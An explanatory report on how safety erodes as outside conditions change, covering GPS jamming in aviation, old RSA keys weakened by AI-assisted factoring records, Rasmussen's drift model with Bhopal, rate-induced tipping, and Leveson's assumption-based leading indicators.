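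A crash in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 is harder to interpret. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), an air ambulance was flying at night to the mountain town of Ruidoso while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The crew's briefing had included a notice about the jamming. When the pilots reported they had lost GPS, the controller gave them headings to fly and asked a supervisor to get the jamming stopped. The military stopped a few minutes later. The pilots then said they could see Ruidoso and land by sight, and the supervisor told the military it could resume jamming. About five minutes later, the aircraft hit a mountain between it and the airport, killing all four people on board.

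The NTSB has not determined the cause of the crash and expects to publish its final report in 2027. In WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026), John Cox, a retired airline pilot, said that losing GPS should not be enough to cause a crash, so something else must have contributed. Experts in the article also said that the pilots should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight.

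But the rules may not have allowed the ground-based option. The NTSB notes that pilots may not use either of the airport's instrument approaches, including the one that relies on ground transmitters, without a local altimeter setting. The airport's automated weather broadcast, a usual source of that setting, was out of service. Three other aircraft reported losing GPS around the same time, and one of those crews had trouble identifying a ground-based navigation aid and needed extra help. The preliminary report does not mention a terrain warning system, so it is unclear whether the aircraft had one or whether the jamming affected it.

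### More interference, but not clearly more accidents

One of IATA's two measures of interference comes from its Flight Data eXchange, which collects automatically recorded aircraft data from more than 300 operators. Between August 2021 and December 2025, the exchange logged about 1.5 million losses of GPS in 30.7 million flights. The table compares the yearly loss rate with the rate of all accidents from IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026).

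| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30.9 | 1.30 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 1.16 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 1.42 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1.32 |

The loss rate rose by 85% in three years, with almost no change in the last year. The provisional figure for 2025 may still rise, because IATA expects to receive some reports of that year's losses late. An earlier IATA estimate for 2025, published in the Indian newspaper The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025), was 59.

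IATA's other source is its Incident Data eXchange, which collects incident reports. According to an IATA press release (2026), reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing rose by 193%. The automatically recorded loss rate rose by only 43% over the same period. The difference may be partly because crews and airlines became more willing to report, and partly because IATA is still developing a way to count spoofing in the automatic data. A receiver that picks up counterfeit signals can keep showing a position, so a switch from jamming to spoofing could leave the loss rate flat while crews face more false warnings. The small rise in the loss rate in 2025 is therefore not very reassuring.

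The world average is also a poor guide to how much interference a particular airline meets. Finnair's chief flight instructor told Hunt that most southbound flights from Helsinki meet interference. LASI.LV's *Šogad dubultojies GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā* reports that Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 disruptions in 2022 and 1,228 in the first eleven months of 2025. Interference has also reached countries where it used to be uncommon. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands had GPS trouble for about twenty minutes in November 2026. Seven of the aircraft bound for Schiphol airport reported problems, and all seven landed safely.

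The accident rate did not rise with GPS losses. It fell in 2023, when losses rose, and in 2025 it was almost the same as in 2022. This is good evidence that an ordinary loss of GPS rarely causes an accident. If the 2025 loss rate applied to all 38.7 million flights that year, there were about 2.2 million losses. Even if GPS loss had caused all 51 accidents that year, that would be about one accident per 43,000 losses.

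It is much weaker evidence that interference has added no risk. If interference had caused one accident in 2022, an 85% increase in exposure would add less than one accident a year, while chance alone typically moves a yearly total of about 50 up or down by about seven. In its summary of the 2024 safety report, IATA (2025) also explained that it excludes accidents related to conflict zones, which are among the most relevant here, because it treats them as security events. The Azerbaijan Airlines crash is therefore presumably missing.

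Accidents in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground are the ones to watch, because terrain warnings exist to prevent them. IATA counted none in 2024. In 2025, a fatal one killed 48 people on a turboprop in the Commonwealth of Independent States, but IATA's press release does not link it to interference.

Several authorities have played down the danger. Latvia's civil aviation agency maintains that the disruptions do not threaten flight safety, because aircraft have several independent systems. The Dutch air traffic service took the same view of the incident in November. They may be right about each event, but the safe outcome of any one flight does not address OPSGROUP's concern, which is how hundreds of such events affect crews.

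### What regulators and airlines have done

According to IATA, most deliberate interference with civil aviation comes from armed forces. Some states have continued it despite ICAO's requests to stop, so regulators and airlines have mostly worked on limiting the consequences.

In June 2025, 13 EU member states asked the European Commission for immediate action on interference with satellite navigation (GNSS). This led to the *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. Its short-term measures include standard phrases that pilots and controllers can use to report interference, and a longer-term aim is to get timely information from armed forces. EASA (2026) added such phrases to its safety bulletin in July. In the United States, the FAA expanded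 its GNSS interference guide for pilots in March 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the new version describes more signs of interference, such as clocks that jump and position sources that disagree.

Even when a crew realise they are being spoofed, they need information that does not come from satellites to judge whether a particular terrain warning is true. IATA recommends one such source, computers on the ground that compare the altitude from an aircraft's pressure sensor with the minimum safe altitude for the area and alert the controller if the aircraft is too low. This would help most where controllers have good coverage and can reach the crew quickly.

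IATA also urges states to keep ground-based landing aids when they retire older navigation equipment. A state that closes its radio beacons and relies on GPS leaves pilots without a backup when GPS fails. In 2024, Finnair avoided this risk by suspending its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month while the airport improved its ground-based landing system.

Monitoring is still incomplete. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found in September that the FAA had identified jamming and spoofing as threats but had not finished assessing the risks or the measures against them. The FAA also had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time. The Department of Transportation, on the FAA's behalf, accepted all nine of the report's recommendations.

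The GAO also found that weak authentication and encryption leave the text messages between pilots and controllers open to forgery. Someone could, for example, send a crew a fake message canceling a clearance. Stronger authentication would help, but it can also weaken with age.

### Old keys and faster factoring

RSA is a widely used method of encrypting and signing data. Its security depends on how hard it is to factor a large number, or find the two prime numbers multiplied to make it. A device can store such a number for decades as a public key and use it to check who signed a message or a software update. An outsider who factors the number can forge signatures that the device will accept. The device still performs the same check, but the check no longer proves who sent the message. This raises p in the formula for expected harm, because a forged message becomes a more likely input. AI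 tools that find flaws in old software can have a similar effect on programs that nobody has altered.

Researchers measure progress in factoring by the size of the published challenge numbers they can factor. The record was 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it rose twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics chips.

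Many older devices use 1,024-bit keys. By the usual formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number should take roughly 30 times as much computing as factoring an 896-bit one. The September records did not break a 1,024-bit key, but Weis considers such keys vulnerable to many organisations that run large numbers of graphics chips in data centres. Some people may also be able to factor larger numbers than the records show, since anyone who breaks a key in order to use it has a reason to keep quiet.

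Some tachographs in European trucks and buses use these keys. A tachograph records how long a driver has driven and rested, so that inspectors can enforce limits meant to prevent fatigue. In 2002 the European Commission's Regulation 1360/2002 specified 1,024-bit RSA keys for the first digital tachographs, which use them to sign their records. Newer models use a different kind of cryptography, but first-generation devices still in vehicles use RSA. Someone who broke a key could make a false record of rest look genuine. This would increase danger only indirectly, by hiding how long a tired driver had driven. The factoring records are not evidence that anyone has done this, and they provide no information about keys in equipment that directly controls a vehicle or a medical device.

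### Relying on what other people control

Aircraft designers relied on governments to keep the satellite frequencies clear, and the tachograph's designers relied on factoring remaining too difficult for a forger, but neither group could control these conditions.

Only one of the two changes can be reversed. The military restored GPS in New Mexico within minutes of a request, but nobody can make factoring difficult again, so the owner of a device with an old key has to replace the key or stop relying on the signature.

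## When does adapting to outside pressure fail to keep a system safe?

An organisation's managers and staff adjust their work every day to prices, deadlines and the number of people on shift, so it can respond to outside changes in a way that a dam cannot when people build houses below it. Many of these adjustments help keep people safe. But an organisation may adapt to the wrong thing, for example by cutting safeguards when its income falls, or adapt in the right direction but too slowly.

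### Three boundaries

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured an organisation's work as a point that moves within three boundaries. If costs get too high, the organisation fails economically. If the work gets too hard, the staff cannot or will not keep doing it. If the work crosses the boundary of safe performance, an accident can happen.

Managers press for lower costs, which moves the work away from economic failure. Staff look for methods that take less effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to push the work towards the boundary of safe performance. People also vary how they work from day to day as conditions change, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of gas molecules. This variation gives them many chances to discover quicker or cheaper methods, and they tend to keep the ones that work.

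This can happen without anyone being reckless. Rasmussen writes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, because whoever wrote the rules could not foresee every situation. Civil servants can even strike by following their rules exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, even if that person was only following established practice.

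The people doing the work often can't tell that they are getting closer to an accident, because dangerous plants have several safeguards and the loss of one has no visible effect. Suppose a plant has four independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in 20. A dangerous fault occurs once a month and causes an accident only if every remaining safeguard fails.

| Safeguards still in use | Chance that a fault causes an accident | Average wait for an accident |
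|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 13,000 years |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 670 years |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 33 years |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 20 months |

Each lost safeguard multiplies the risk by 20. Even with only two left, the plant has about a 74% chance of getting through ten years without an accident, so its managers can learn very little about its safety from a clean record. The danger is greatest when different departments each give up one safeguard and assume that the other three still work. As Rasmussen puts it, the limit of safe behaviour for one person depends on which defences others have already weakened.

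Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Overloaded trucks, too many passengers and extra equipment had made the ship less stable. The company had transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and time pressure had shaped the crew's habits. Each department was trying to save time or money in its own work, and none could easily see the combined effect.

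Practical drift can have a cause outside the organisation. For example, falling prices can indirectly cause a chemical tank to leak by leading people to spend less on maintaining it.

### Bhopal

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous gas. At least 2,000 people died and at least 10,000 were permanently disabled, according to Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*. The Indian government blamed workers for improper maintenance.

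*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives a longer history. The plant was losing money, and its owner, Union Carbide, ordered cost cuts without considering how they might affect safety. The operating manual said staff should never fill the tanks more than half full and should keep the chemical cool with a refrigeration unit. Staff followed neither instruction. Maintenance, training and supervision declined, and critical jobs went undone when someone called in sick.

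Turning off the refrigeration unit, probably to save money, let the chemical get warmer. The heat would have set off the high-temperature alarm, so someone raised the alarm's threshold. The plant lost both a safeguard and the early warning that the safeguard was missing. Pilots who silence terrain alarms because of GPS spoofing face a similar problem, although they have evidence that many of those alarms are false.

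Two years before the disaster, an audit found that many safety devices were broken or inadequate, including alarms and the gas scrubber. It also listed most of the practices that later led directly to the release, such as cleaning filters without first blocking off the pipes. Union Carbide did not make sure anyone fixed these problems. A year before the disaster, a similar accident killed one person, and the plant still did not correct its dangerous practices.

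According to Marais and Leveson, the plant had moved over many years into a state where almost any change in routine could have caused an accident. The table above makes this plausible, because when most safeguards are gone, the fault that finally causes the accident matters much less than the missing safeguards.

### Simulating drift

Rasmussen's picture shows the direction of the drift, but not how fast it happens or whether it would stop. Morrison and Wears turned it into a system dynamics model, which is a set of equations for quantities that affect each other through feedback. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes the model. It places work on a single scale from less safe to safer. It combines cost and workload into one pressure that pushes work down the scale, while pressure for safety pushes it up. Work also deviates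 at random, and an accident happens when a deviation crosses the true limit of safety.

Nobody in the organisation knows where the true limit is until an accident happens, so people rely on a marginal boundary, which is their estimate of the limit plus some room for error. When work crosses the marginal boundary without an accident, they pull it back towards safety. But they also conclude that the riskier position was acceptable, so they move the marginal boundary closer to the estimated limit, which weakens the pressure for safety from then on. After a period of cheaper work with no accident, managers also treat the lower cost as normal and push for further savings.

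Both of these feedback loops reinforce themselves. The 2017 conference version, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reports that the simulations reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen and others had described, in which an organisation keeps "flirting with the margin" at a very high risk of catastrophe. Such an organisation may still look stable. Cook and Rasmussen's *Going Solid* (2005), which applies the same model to patient safety, uses "stable" to mean only that the work moves in small steps, which it can do close to the limit.

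The simulations are a useful check on the theory's logic because they confirm that the pressures Rasmussen described are enough to produce drift. But they were checked against other people's descriptions, not measurements from a real organisation, so they do not show how fast real safety margins shrink, or how often they shrink at all. Größler built a simulation of the Bhopal accident with the same limitation and argued that such models can still be worth building if used cautiously.

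Nizar and colleagues extended the model to shipping companies, where managers on shore and crews at sea see different things. When the managers cut costs, the crew's workload rises and they take shortcuts. In one scenario the managers do not know about the shortcuts, and in the other they know and take them into account. Nizar and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times for each length of simulation.

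| Length of run | Average accidents, shortcuts hidden | Average accidents, shortcuts known | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 | 41% |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 | 42% |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 | 41% |

Nizar and colleagues chose the quantities in their model by assumption, so the change in accidents over time is more informative than the number of accidents, which is not a forecast for any real company. When shortcuts are hidden, there are 0.40 accidents a year in the one-year runs but 0.87 a year in the 15-year runs. Each run starts in balance and the drift takes time to build up, so a one-year trial would make the operation look more than twice as safe as it later becomes. The difference between the scenarios in the one-year runs could also be due to chance, but over 15 years it is too large for that.

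Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe work visible and let people practise working near it, which is consistent with the benefit of knowing about shortcuts. He expected less from wider safety margins, because people adapt to those too. Safety campaigns help, but only while they continue.

An extra safeguard can even make people less careful. Marais and Leveson describe a US Air Force system with a relief valve and a backup valve that the operator was supposed to open if the first failed. The first valve stayed shut, but its indicator lights came on because they only detected electrical power at the valve. The operator therefore left the backup closed, and there was an explosion. The engineers had not checked the wiring because they were relying on the backup.

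Reported incidents can fall without a system becoming safer. When the US Federal Aviation Administration promised not to prosecute pilots who reported near-collisions, reports tripled, according to Marais and Leveson. When it withdrew the promise, reports fell to about a sixth. The actual number of near-collisions presumably changed much less.

### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Rasmussen supported his theory with court reports on accidents such as Bhopal, Zeebrugge, the chemical plant explosion at Flixborough in England, and Chernobyl. This is a weak test, because anyone who knows that a plant exploded can search its history for mistakes and will usually find some. Reiman and Rollenhagen note that major accidents have proved theories of safety wrong, at least until someone explained them as fitting an existing theory.

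Chernobyl is a good reason to take this objection seriously. Rasmussen attributed all of these accidents to pressure for cost-effectiveness in "an aggressive, competitive environment", but Chernobyl was a state power station in the Soviet Union and had no commercial competitors. The theory could be broadened to include the other pressures on its staff, but if any pressure counts, it is hard to imagine an accident the theory could not explain.

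Investigators rarely study firms that cut costs without having an accident, and accident investigations alone can't show whether neglecting maintenance predicts accidents. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 plants have a major accident and that 9 of those 10 had neglected maintenance. If only 90 of the other 990 plants had also neglected it, then 9% of neglectful plants had an accident, compared with 0.1% of the rest, and neglect is a valuable warning sign. If 891 of the other 990 had neglected it, the accident rate was 1% in both groups, and neglect predicts nothing. Investigating only the accidents would reveal neglect in 9 cases out of 10 either way.

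Leveson concedes that people may recognise some warning signs only in hindsight and that, before an accident, weak signals often seem like noise. But the Bhopal auditors saw that the gas scrubber and alarms did not work two years before the disaster, so investigators did not invent the drift afterwards. We don't know how many similar plants had equally bad audits and no disaster.

The US Space Shuttle showed the same warning signs whether or not a flight ended in an accident. Dulac and colleagues report that outside pressure to justify the Shuttle's cost encouraged NASA to fly more often, which left less time for maintenance and testing. At any one time, there were more than 3,000 waivers for about 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle. These waivers allowed flights to go ahead despite unresolved problems, and they applied to the many flights that returned safely as well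 as the two that killed their crews. They were a good reason to think the Shuttle was dangerous, but they did not help predict which flight would fail.

A better test is to follow organisations before the outcome is known. In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols (1999) studied two nuclear power plants over several years and concluded that organisations can drift towards disaster unless they keep enough resources, in the right places, to learn from unusual events. The plant with the better reputation for safety changed its behaviour after a large cut in resources. The publisher's press release, *CASE STUDY SAYS NUCLEAR PLANTS, HIGH-RISK ORG'S SHOULD DEVOTE MORE RESOURCES* (INFORMS, 1999), adds that organisations closer to the limit rely on fixing problems afterwards instead of preparing for them.

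Marcus and Nichols's study of two plants is some of the best evidence for drift, because it does not start from an accident. It also suggests that drift is not inevitable, since it found that a threatened organisation can recover. But two plants are far too few to estimate how often a cut in resources leads to an accident.

Other research is less helpful. Berman and Wright's *Organisational Amnesia* discusses high-performing companies whose standards slipped so gradually that they found it hard to notice. Its recent examples, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, all ended in major accidents, so they have the same selection problem as Rasmussen's. Researchers have also studied organisations with long records of safety, such as air traffic control, but Dulac and colleagues argue that safety is the main purpose of those organisations. Those organisations' success is a poor guide to a chemical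 company that has to choose between safety and profit.

Software companies may be an easier place to test the theory, because they record a lot of what their staff do. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) proposes a way to measure drift from quantities such as how a team divides its effort. Ordinary alarms can be misleading for these quantities, which are shares that add up to 100%. For instance, maintenance might fall from 50% of the team's time to 45%, or from 6% to 1%. Both are drops of five percentage points, but the second cuts maintenance by five-sixths. Krasnovsky leaves testing the hypotheses to later work.

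The objection therefore weakens the use of drift to predict accidents more than its use in auditing safeguards. Nobody has shown that cost-cutting in general predicts accidents well. But an auditor who finds a broken gas scrubber does not need that evidence, because losing a safeguard makes a plant more dangerous whatever happened at other plants.

### Adapting too slowly

An organisation can also respond to the right danger, in the right way, and still fail because the environment changes too fast. Rate-induced tipping is a lasting change in a system's state that happens because of the speed of an outside change, and not only its size. A simple equation illustrates it:

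dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, with λ = rt

Here x is the state of the system, and λ is a condition in the environment that rises at a constant speed r. The constant μ is positive and limits how fast the system can adapt.

If the environment stops changing, λ is fixed and the system has two resting points, where (x + λ)² = μ. The one at x = −λ − √μ is stable, meaning the system returns to it after a small disturbance. The one at x = −λ + √μ is a point of no return, above which x rises without limit. Both points exist for every λ, so the system has a safe state to return to however much the environment has changed.

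But as λ rises, the safe state moves down at speed r, and the system has to follow it. Since a square cannot be negative, dx/dt is never below −μ, so x cannot fall faster than μ. If r is greater than μ, the safe state moves away faster than the system can follow.

It is easier to see what happens by measuring the system's position relative to the moving environment. With y = x + λ, the equation becomes

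dy/dt = y² − μ + r

Let μ = 1. The safe state is then always at y = −1 and the point of no return at y = +1. The table compares two systems that both start in the safe state but face slightly different rates of change.

| Time | y when r = 0.9 | y when r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| 4 | −0.34 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −0.32 | 0.23 |
| 8 | −0.32 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −0.32 | Escaped |

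At r = 0.9, the system falls behind at first but then follows the safe state at a fixed distance. At r = 1.1, it never settles, and it escapes after about 9 time units.

Spot checks could miss this. In the faster-changing case, an inspector who checked at times 2, 4 and 6 would correctly find each time that a safe state exists and that the system would return to it if the environment stopped changing. The trend is also misleading, because y rises most slowly around time 4, when the system is already on its way to failing. After time 8, the system can no longer recover even if the environment stops changing.

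The amount of change matters as well as its speed, r. At r = 1.1, the environment has to change by about 8.8 units before the system passes the point of no return. At r = 2, about 3.1 units are enough, and at r = 0.9, no amount of change is enough.

To catch the problem, an inspector would have to compare how fast conditions are changing with how fast the organisation can respond. Rasmussen pointed out that technology changes faster than management, and management changes faster than the law. He reported that US regulators typically needed 6 to 10 years to write detailed safety rules. If an industry replaces its equipment every four years, rules that take eight years to write will be two generations out of date when regulators issue them, even if they were right for the equipment in use at the start. Rasmussen describes one response, a general legal duty on employers to keep workplaces free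 of recognised hazards, which leaves the details to people who can update them sooner.

A system can fall behind without tipping, though. The Texas programme that upgrades nine dams a year has a long backlog, but the backlog does not by itself make each upgrade harder. In the equation, by contrast, the system's ability to catch up weakens once y is above zero and reverses once y passes 1. A hospital might have a similar problem if overwork drove away the experienced nurses who train new ones, because it would then have less capacity to adapt just when it needed more.

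### Systems that help each other adapt

Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*, built a model in which many systems depend on one another to adapt. They started with a single system:

dx/dt = −x² + 1 − (E − ε)²

dε/dt = α(E − ε)

Here x measures how well the system is doing, E is the state of the environment, and ε is the environment that would suit the system best. The system adapts by moving ε towards E at a speed that depends on α. When ε equals E, x settles at 1, and if x falls below −1 the system does not recover.

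If E rises steadily at rate r, ε lags behind it by a distance that approaches r/α. As long as r is less than α, the system can survive at a lower level, x = √(1 − (r/α)²). For example, x settles at 0.8 if r is 60% of α. If r is greater than α and the change continues for long enough, the system collapses.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then connected many such systems in a network and made each one's α depend on its neighbours. A healthy neighbour contributes fully to a system's ability to adapt, a struggling one less, and a collapsed one nothing. When every system is healthy, the average α is 1, but a system with half the average number of connections has an α of 0.5.

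In one run with 10 systems and r = 0.7, the systems with few connections collapsed first, which reduced the α of the better connected ones, and these collapsed later. A single system with an α of 1 that started out healthy would have survived this rate of change, settling at about 0.71. So checking that the average member can keep up is not enough, because the collapse of the weakest members can bring down the rest.

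In simulations of 30 networks of 1,000 systems each, every system in every network collapsed above a critical rate of change. In a narrow range just below that rate, only some networks survived.

The order of collapse depends on the assumption that connections only help. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that connections can also spread shocks, so the best connected systems might fail first. Banks that lend to one another are an example. The model is not fitted to data from any real network, and the paper's possible cases, from coral reefs to financial markets, are illustrations. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that nobody has explicitly tested forests for rate-induced tipping. They add that data on both the outside change and the outcome are scarce, and that general statistical methods for fitting such models are lacking.

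Adaptation can fail when the environment changes too quickly. If the sea warms slowly, corals that tolerate heat can survive, reproduce and spread to other reefs. If it warms quickly, the reefs may decline before those corals can spread, even if the final temperature is the same.

### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Critical slowing down is the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small disturbances as its stable state weakens. Researchers have proposed it as a warning sign that could work without detailed knowledge of the system.

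The first equation in this section shows where the idea comes from. Suppose λ is fixed but μ slowly falls towards zero, so that the safe state and the point of no return move closer until they meet. A small disturbance near the safe state shrinks in proportion to e^(−2√μ t), so recovery takes ten times as long if μ falls from 1 to 0.01.

If small random disturbances keep hitting the system, slower recovery also has two effects that an observer can measure without adding a deliberate disturbance. New disturbances arrive before the system has recovered from earlier ones, so their effects add up and the system's state varies more. In this example, the variance rises tenfold. Each measurement also becomes more like the previous one, with the correlation between measurements one time unit apart rising from 0.14 to 0.82.

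The sign should therefore work best when the stable state weakens gradually, the disturbances are small and constant in strength, and there are many measurements. Yearly audits of a plant will not produce enough data. Hourly records of a hospital's waiting times might, although the waiting times may not follow this equation.

A single large shock can push a system too far from its stable state to return, even if that state has not weakened. The system's recovery from small disturbances does not slow beforehand, so monitoring for that slowdown misses the danger.

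Rapid outside change also makes warning signs harder to detect. In the example with r = 1.1, μ never changes, so a test that assumes a nearly constant environment would find the same healthy recovery rate of 2 at every moment. In the moving system, however, small disturbances shrink more and more slowly until about time 4, and then they grow. An observer would have only those four time units to notice the slowing, which is too short for a reliable estimate of variance or correlation. If r instead rose slowly from 0 to 0.9, the recovery rate would fall from 2 to about 0.63, and there might be time to detect the decline. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly criticize existing warning signs, many of which come from theories that assume a system is close to equilibrium in a nearly constant environment.

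A more variable environment can cause false alarms even when the system is as resilient as before. If outside disturbances double in size, the variance of the system's state quadruples. If bad weather starts to last for weeks instead of days, measurements taken close together become more alike. Both changes make the system look as if it is recovering more slowly, so an observer also has to measure the disturbances.

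If the danger is rare, most warnings from even a fairly accurate method would be false, as with the sepsis alerts. Studying only past collapses can also make the method look better than it is, just as reading only accident reports can make drift look inevitable. A system that collapsed by chance probably moved toward collapse first, but those studies miss the systems that moved just as far and came back.

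It can also take a long time to find out whether an alarm was right. Boulton, Lenton and Boers (2022), cited by Vasconcelos and colleagues, reported that the Amazon rainforest had lost a lot of its resilience since the early 2000s. The forest as a whole has not collapsed, so it is too early to say whether the alarm was right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues want future warning signs to be based on the mechanisms of each system. Leveson reached a similar conclusion about industrial safety, where decades of work on general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs, have made little progress. Leveson proposes starting instead from the assumptions that make a particular system safe. At Bhopal, one assumption was that the refrigeration unit would stay on, which could have been checked without a long series of data or a theory of tipping.

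## How can an assessor record what a safety claim assumes about the world?

People can check an assumption only if they know that safety depends on it. Leveson proposes a method for finding such assumptions, protecting them and checking them for as long as a system is in use.

The idea comes from assumption-based planning, which the US research organisation RAND developed mainly to help the US Army plan for the medium and long term. Nobody can forecast reliably that far ahead, but planners can ask which assumptions a plan depends on and whether they could plausibly fail. Leveson asks the same questions about a safety design.

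### Finding the assumptions

Leveson's main engineering example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots when another aircraft is dangerously close and tells them to climb or descend. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent, such as a mid-air collision, then lists the hazards that could lead to them. For example, two aircraft might come closer than the minimum separation, or TCAS itself might contribute to a pilot losing control.

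The analyst then uses STPA, the hazard analysis in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, to work out how each hazard could arise. For every action that affects safety, the analyst asks what would happen if someone left it out, did it when it was unsafe, did it at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. For instance, a pilot might keep climbing past the target altitude. Engineers design safeguards against these scenarios, and the analyst writes down the assumptions that must hold for each safeguard to work.

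Several of the assumptions behind TCAS are about its environment:

| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Airliners fly at no more than 600 knots, so two can approach each other at up to 1,200 | Faster aircraft |
| There are at most 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles | Busier airspace, or rules that let aircraft fly closer together |
| Every aircraft has a working transponder, the radio whose signals TCAS reads | New kinds of aircraft without one |
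| The other aircraft will not make a sudden manoeuvre that defeats the escape | Unmanned aircraft |
| Every aircraft has a legal identification number | A country that fails to issue them |

The TCAS designers thought that traffic might reach 24 aircraft by 1990 and would go no higher over the next 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on that figure, so someone has to redo them if traffic exceeds it. This assumption is unusually easy to manage because it has an end date.

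A safeguard can also add an assumption. Instructions to climb or descend could distract a pilot during take-off, so the designers let pilots switch them off. The designers then had to assume that pilots would do so only during take-off or on the final approach to parallel runways.

### What to do about each assumption

Engineers can take what Leveson calls shaping actions, which make some assumptions harder to break. For example, a drying agent in a tank keeps out moisture that would corrode the metal. Hedging actions prepare for an assumption to fail. The sea wall at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan was a shaping action, because it kept out the waves that its designers considered likely. A suitable hedging action would have been to design the plant to keep some power even if the sea got past the wall.

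A signpost is a foreseen change that triggers a planned review or response. For TCAS, a signpost could be traffic reaching 20 aircraft within 5 nautical miles, which would leave time to redo the calculations before the number reached 24. Signposts do not help with changes that nobody foresaw, so Leveson adds assumption checking. While the system is in use, staff keep checking whether each assumption still holds, regardless of what might have made it false.

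A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows why this is necessary. The designers of TCAS had assumed that two controllers would be on duty on the ground, that pilots would follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it, and that airlines would train them to do so. The control centre involved had been operating with fewer than two controllers on duty at night for some time. The airline had not trained its pilots to follow TCAS over a controller for a long time, and apparently nobody was making sure that it did. Nobody had checked whether pilots followed TCAS either. An audit could have found the staffing and training problems before the collision without examining TCAS itself.

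For each leading indicator, Leveson recommends recording the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it no longer holds. The record should also name the people responsible for checking and following up. Those people may need to be independent of the project's managers, who are under pressure to keep the project going. Agreeing on the response beforehand helps because people tend to play down a warning that conflicts with their other goals.

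Leveson's example is an independent safety authority that NASA set up after the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003. The authority could only protect the Shuttle if engineers submitted their decisions to it, and they might start to avoid it if approvals took too long. The indicator is therefore the time an approval takes, which can rise before anyone bypasses the authority. Leveson says NASA should investigate a significant increase but doesn't give a number, so managers can keep deciding that the latest increase is not yet significant.

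### NASA's 600 metrics

Before the loss of Columbia, the Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month. According to Leveson, none of them helped predict the accident or showed that the programme was drifting towards higher risk.

A single accident cannot show that all 600 metrics were useless, since some might have predicted other accidents. But the likely number of false alarms supports the complaint. If each metric has a 1% chance of looking alarming in a given month when nothing is wrong, 600 metrics produce six false alarms a month on average, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

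A metric is easier to interpret if it tests an assumption. For example, people knew that the Shuttle had thousands of waivers, but a count of waivers means little by itself. If an assessor has recorded that safety depends on waivers being rare, a count in the thousands shows that the assumption is false. Leveson lists waivers becoming routine among the causes of the Columbia accident.

There is some evidence that the method finds warning signs that staff have missed. Dokas and colleagues, whose work Leveson describes, applied a version of it to a drinking water treatment plant. They identified 43 warning signs, six of which the plant already used. Managers and staff considered 14 of the 43 important enough to add to their safety system. This shows that the people running the plant found the results useful, but not that the new signs prevented any harm.

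### Could it fail, or how likely is it to fail?

At the start of a project, analysts commonly estimate how likely each hazard is before anyone has worked out what could cause it. They may then drop the unlikely ones. Leveson would instead keep an assumption under consideration if it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime.

Her main reason is that estimates of likelihood are often badly wrong. Engineers assumed that a type of battery failure on the Boeing 787 would happen once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures that early would have been about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was about 385 times the assumed one, although two failures are too few to measure the true rate precisely.

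Leveson also lists well-known accidents, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, in systems whose calculated accident probability was one in a billion or less. This is weaker evidence, because the list leaves out systems with equally low estimates that never failed. Suppose airliners fly 50 million hours a year and have 100 possible fatal faults, each with a true chance of one in a billion per hour. About five such accidents would happen each year even if every estimate were correct.

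Her other reason is that people judge an event to be unlikely if they cannot easily think of a way it could happen. They are also better at imagining dramatic events than gradual ones, such as a slow shift in social attitudes. An assessor who relies on a sense of what is likely will therefore tend to overlook environment drift in particular.

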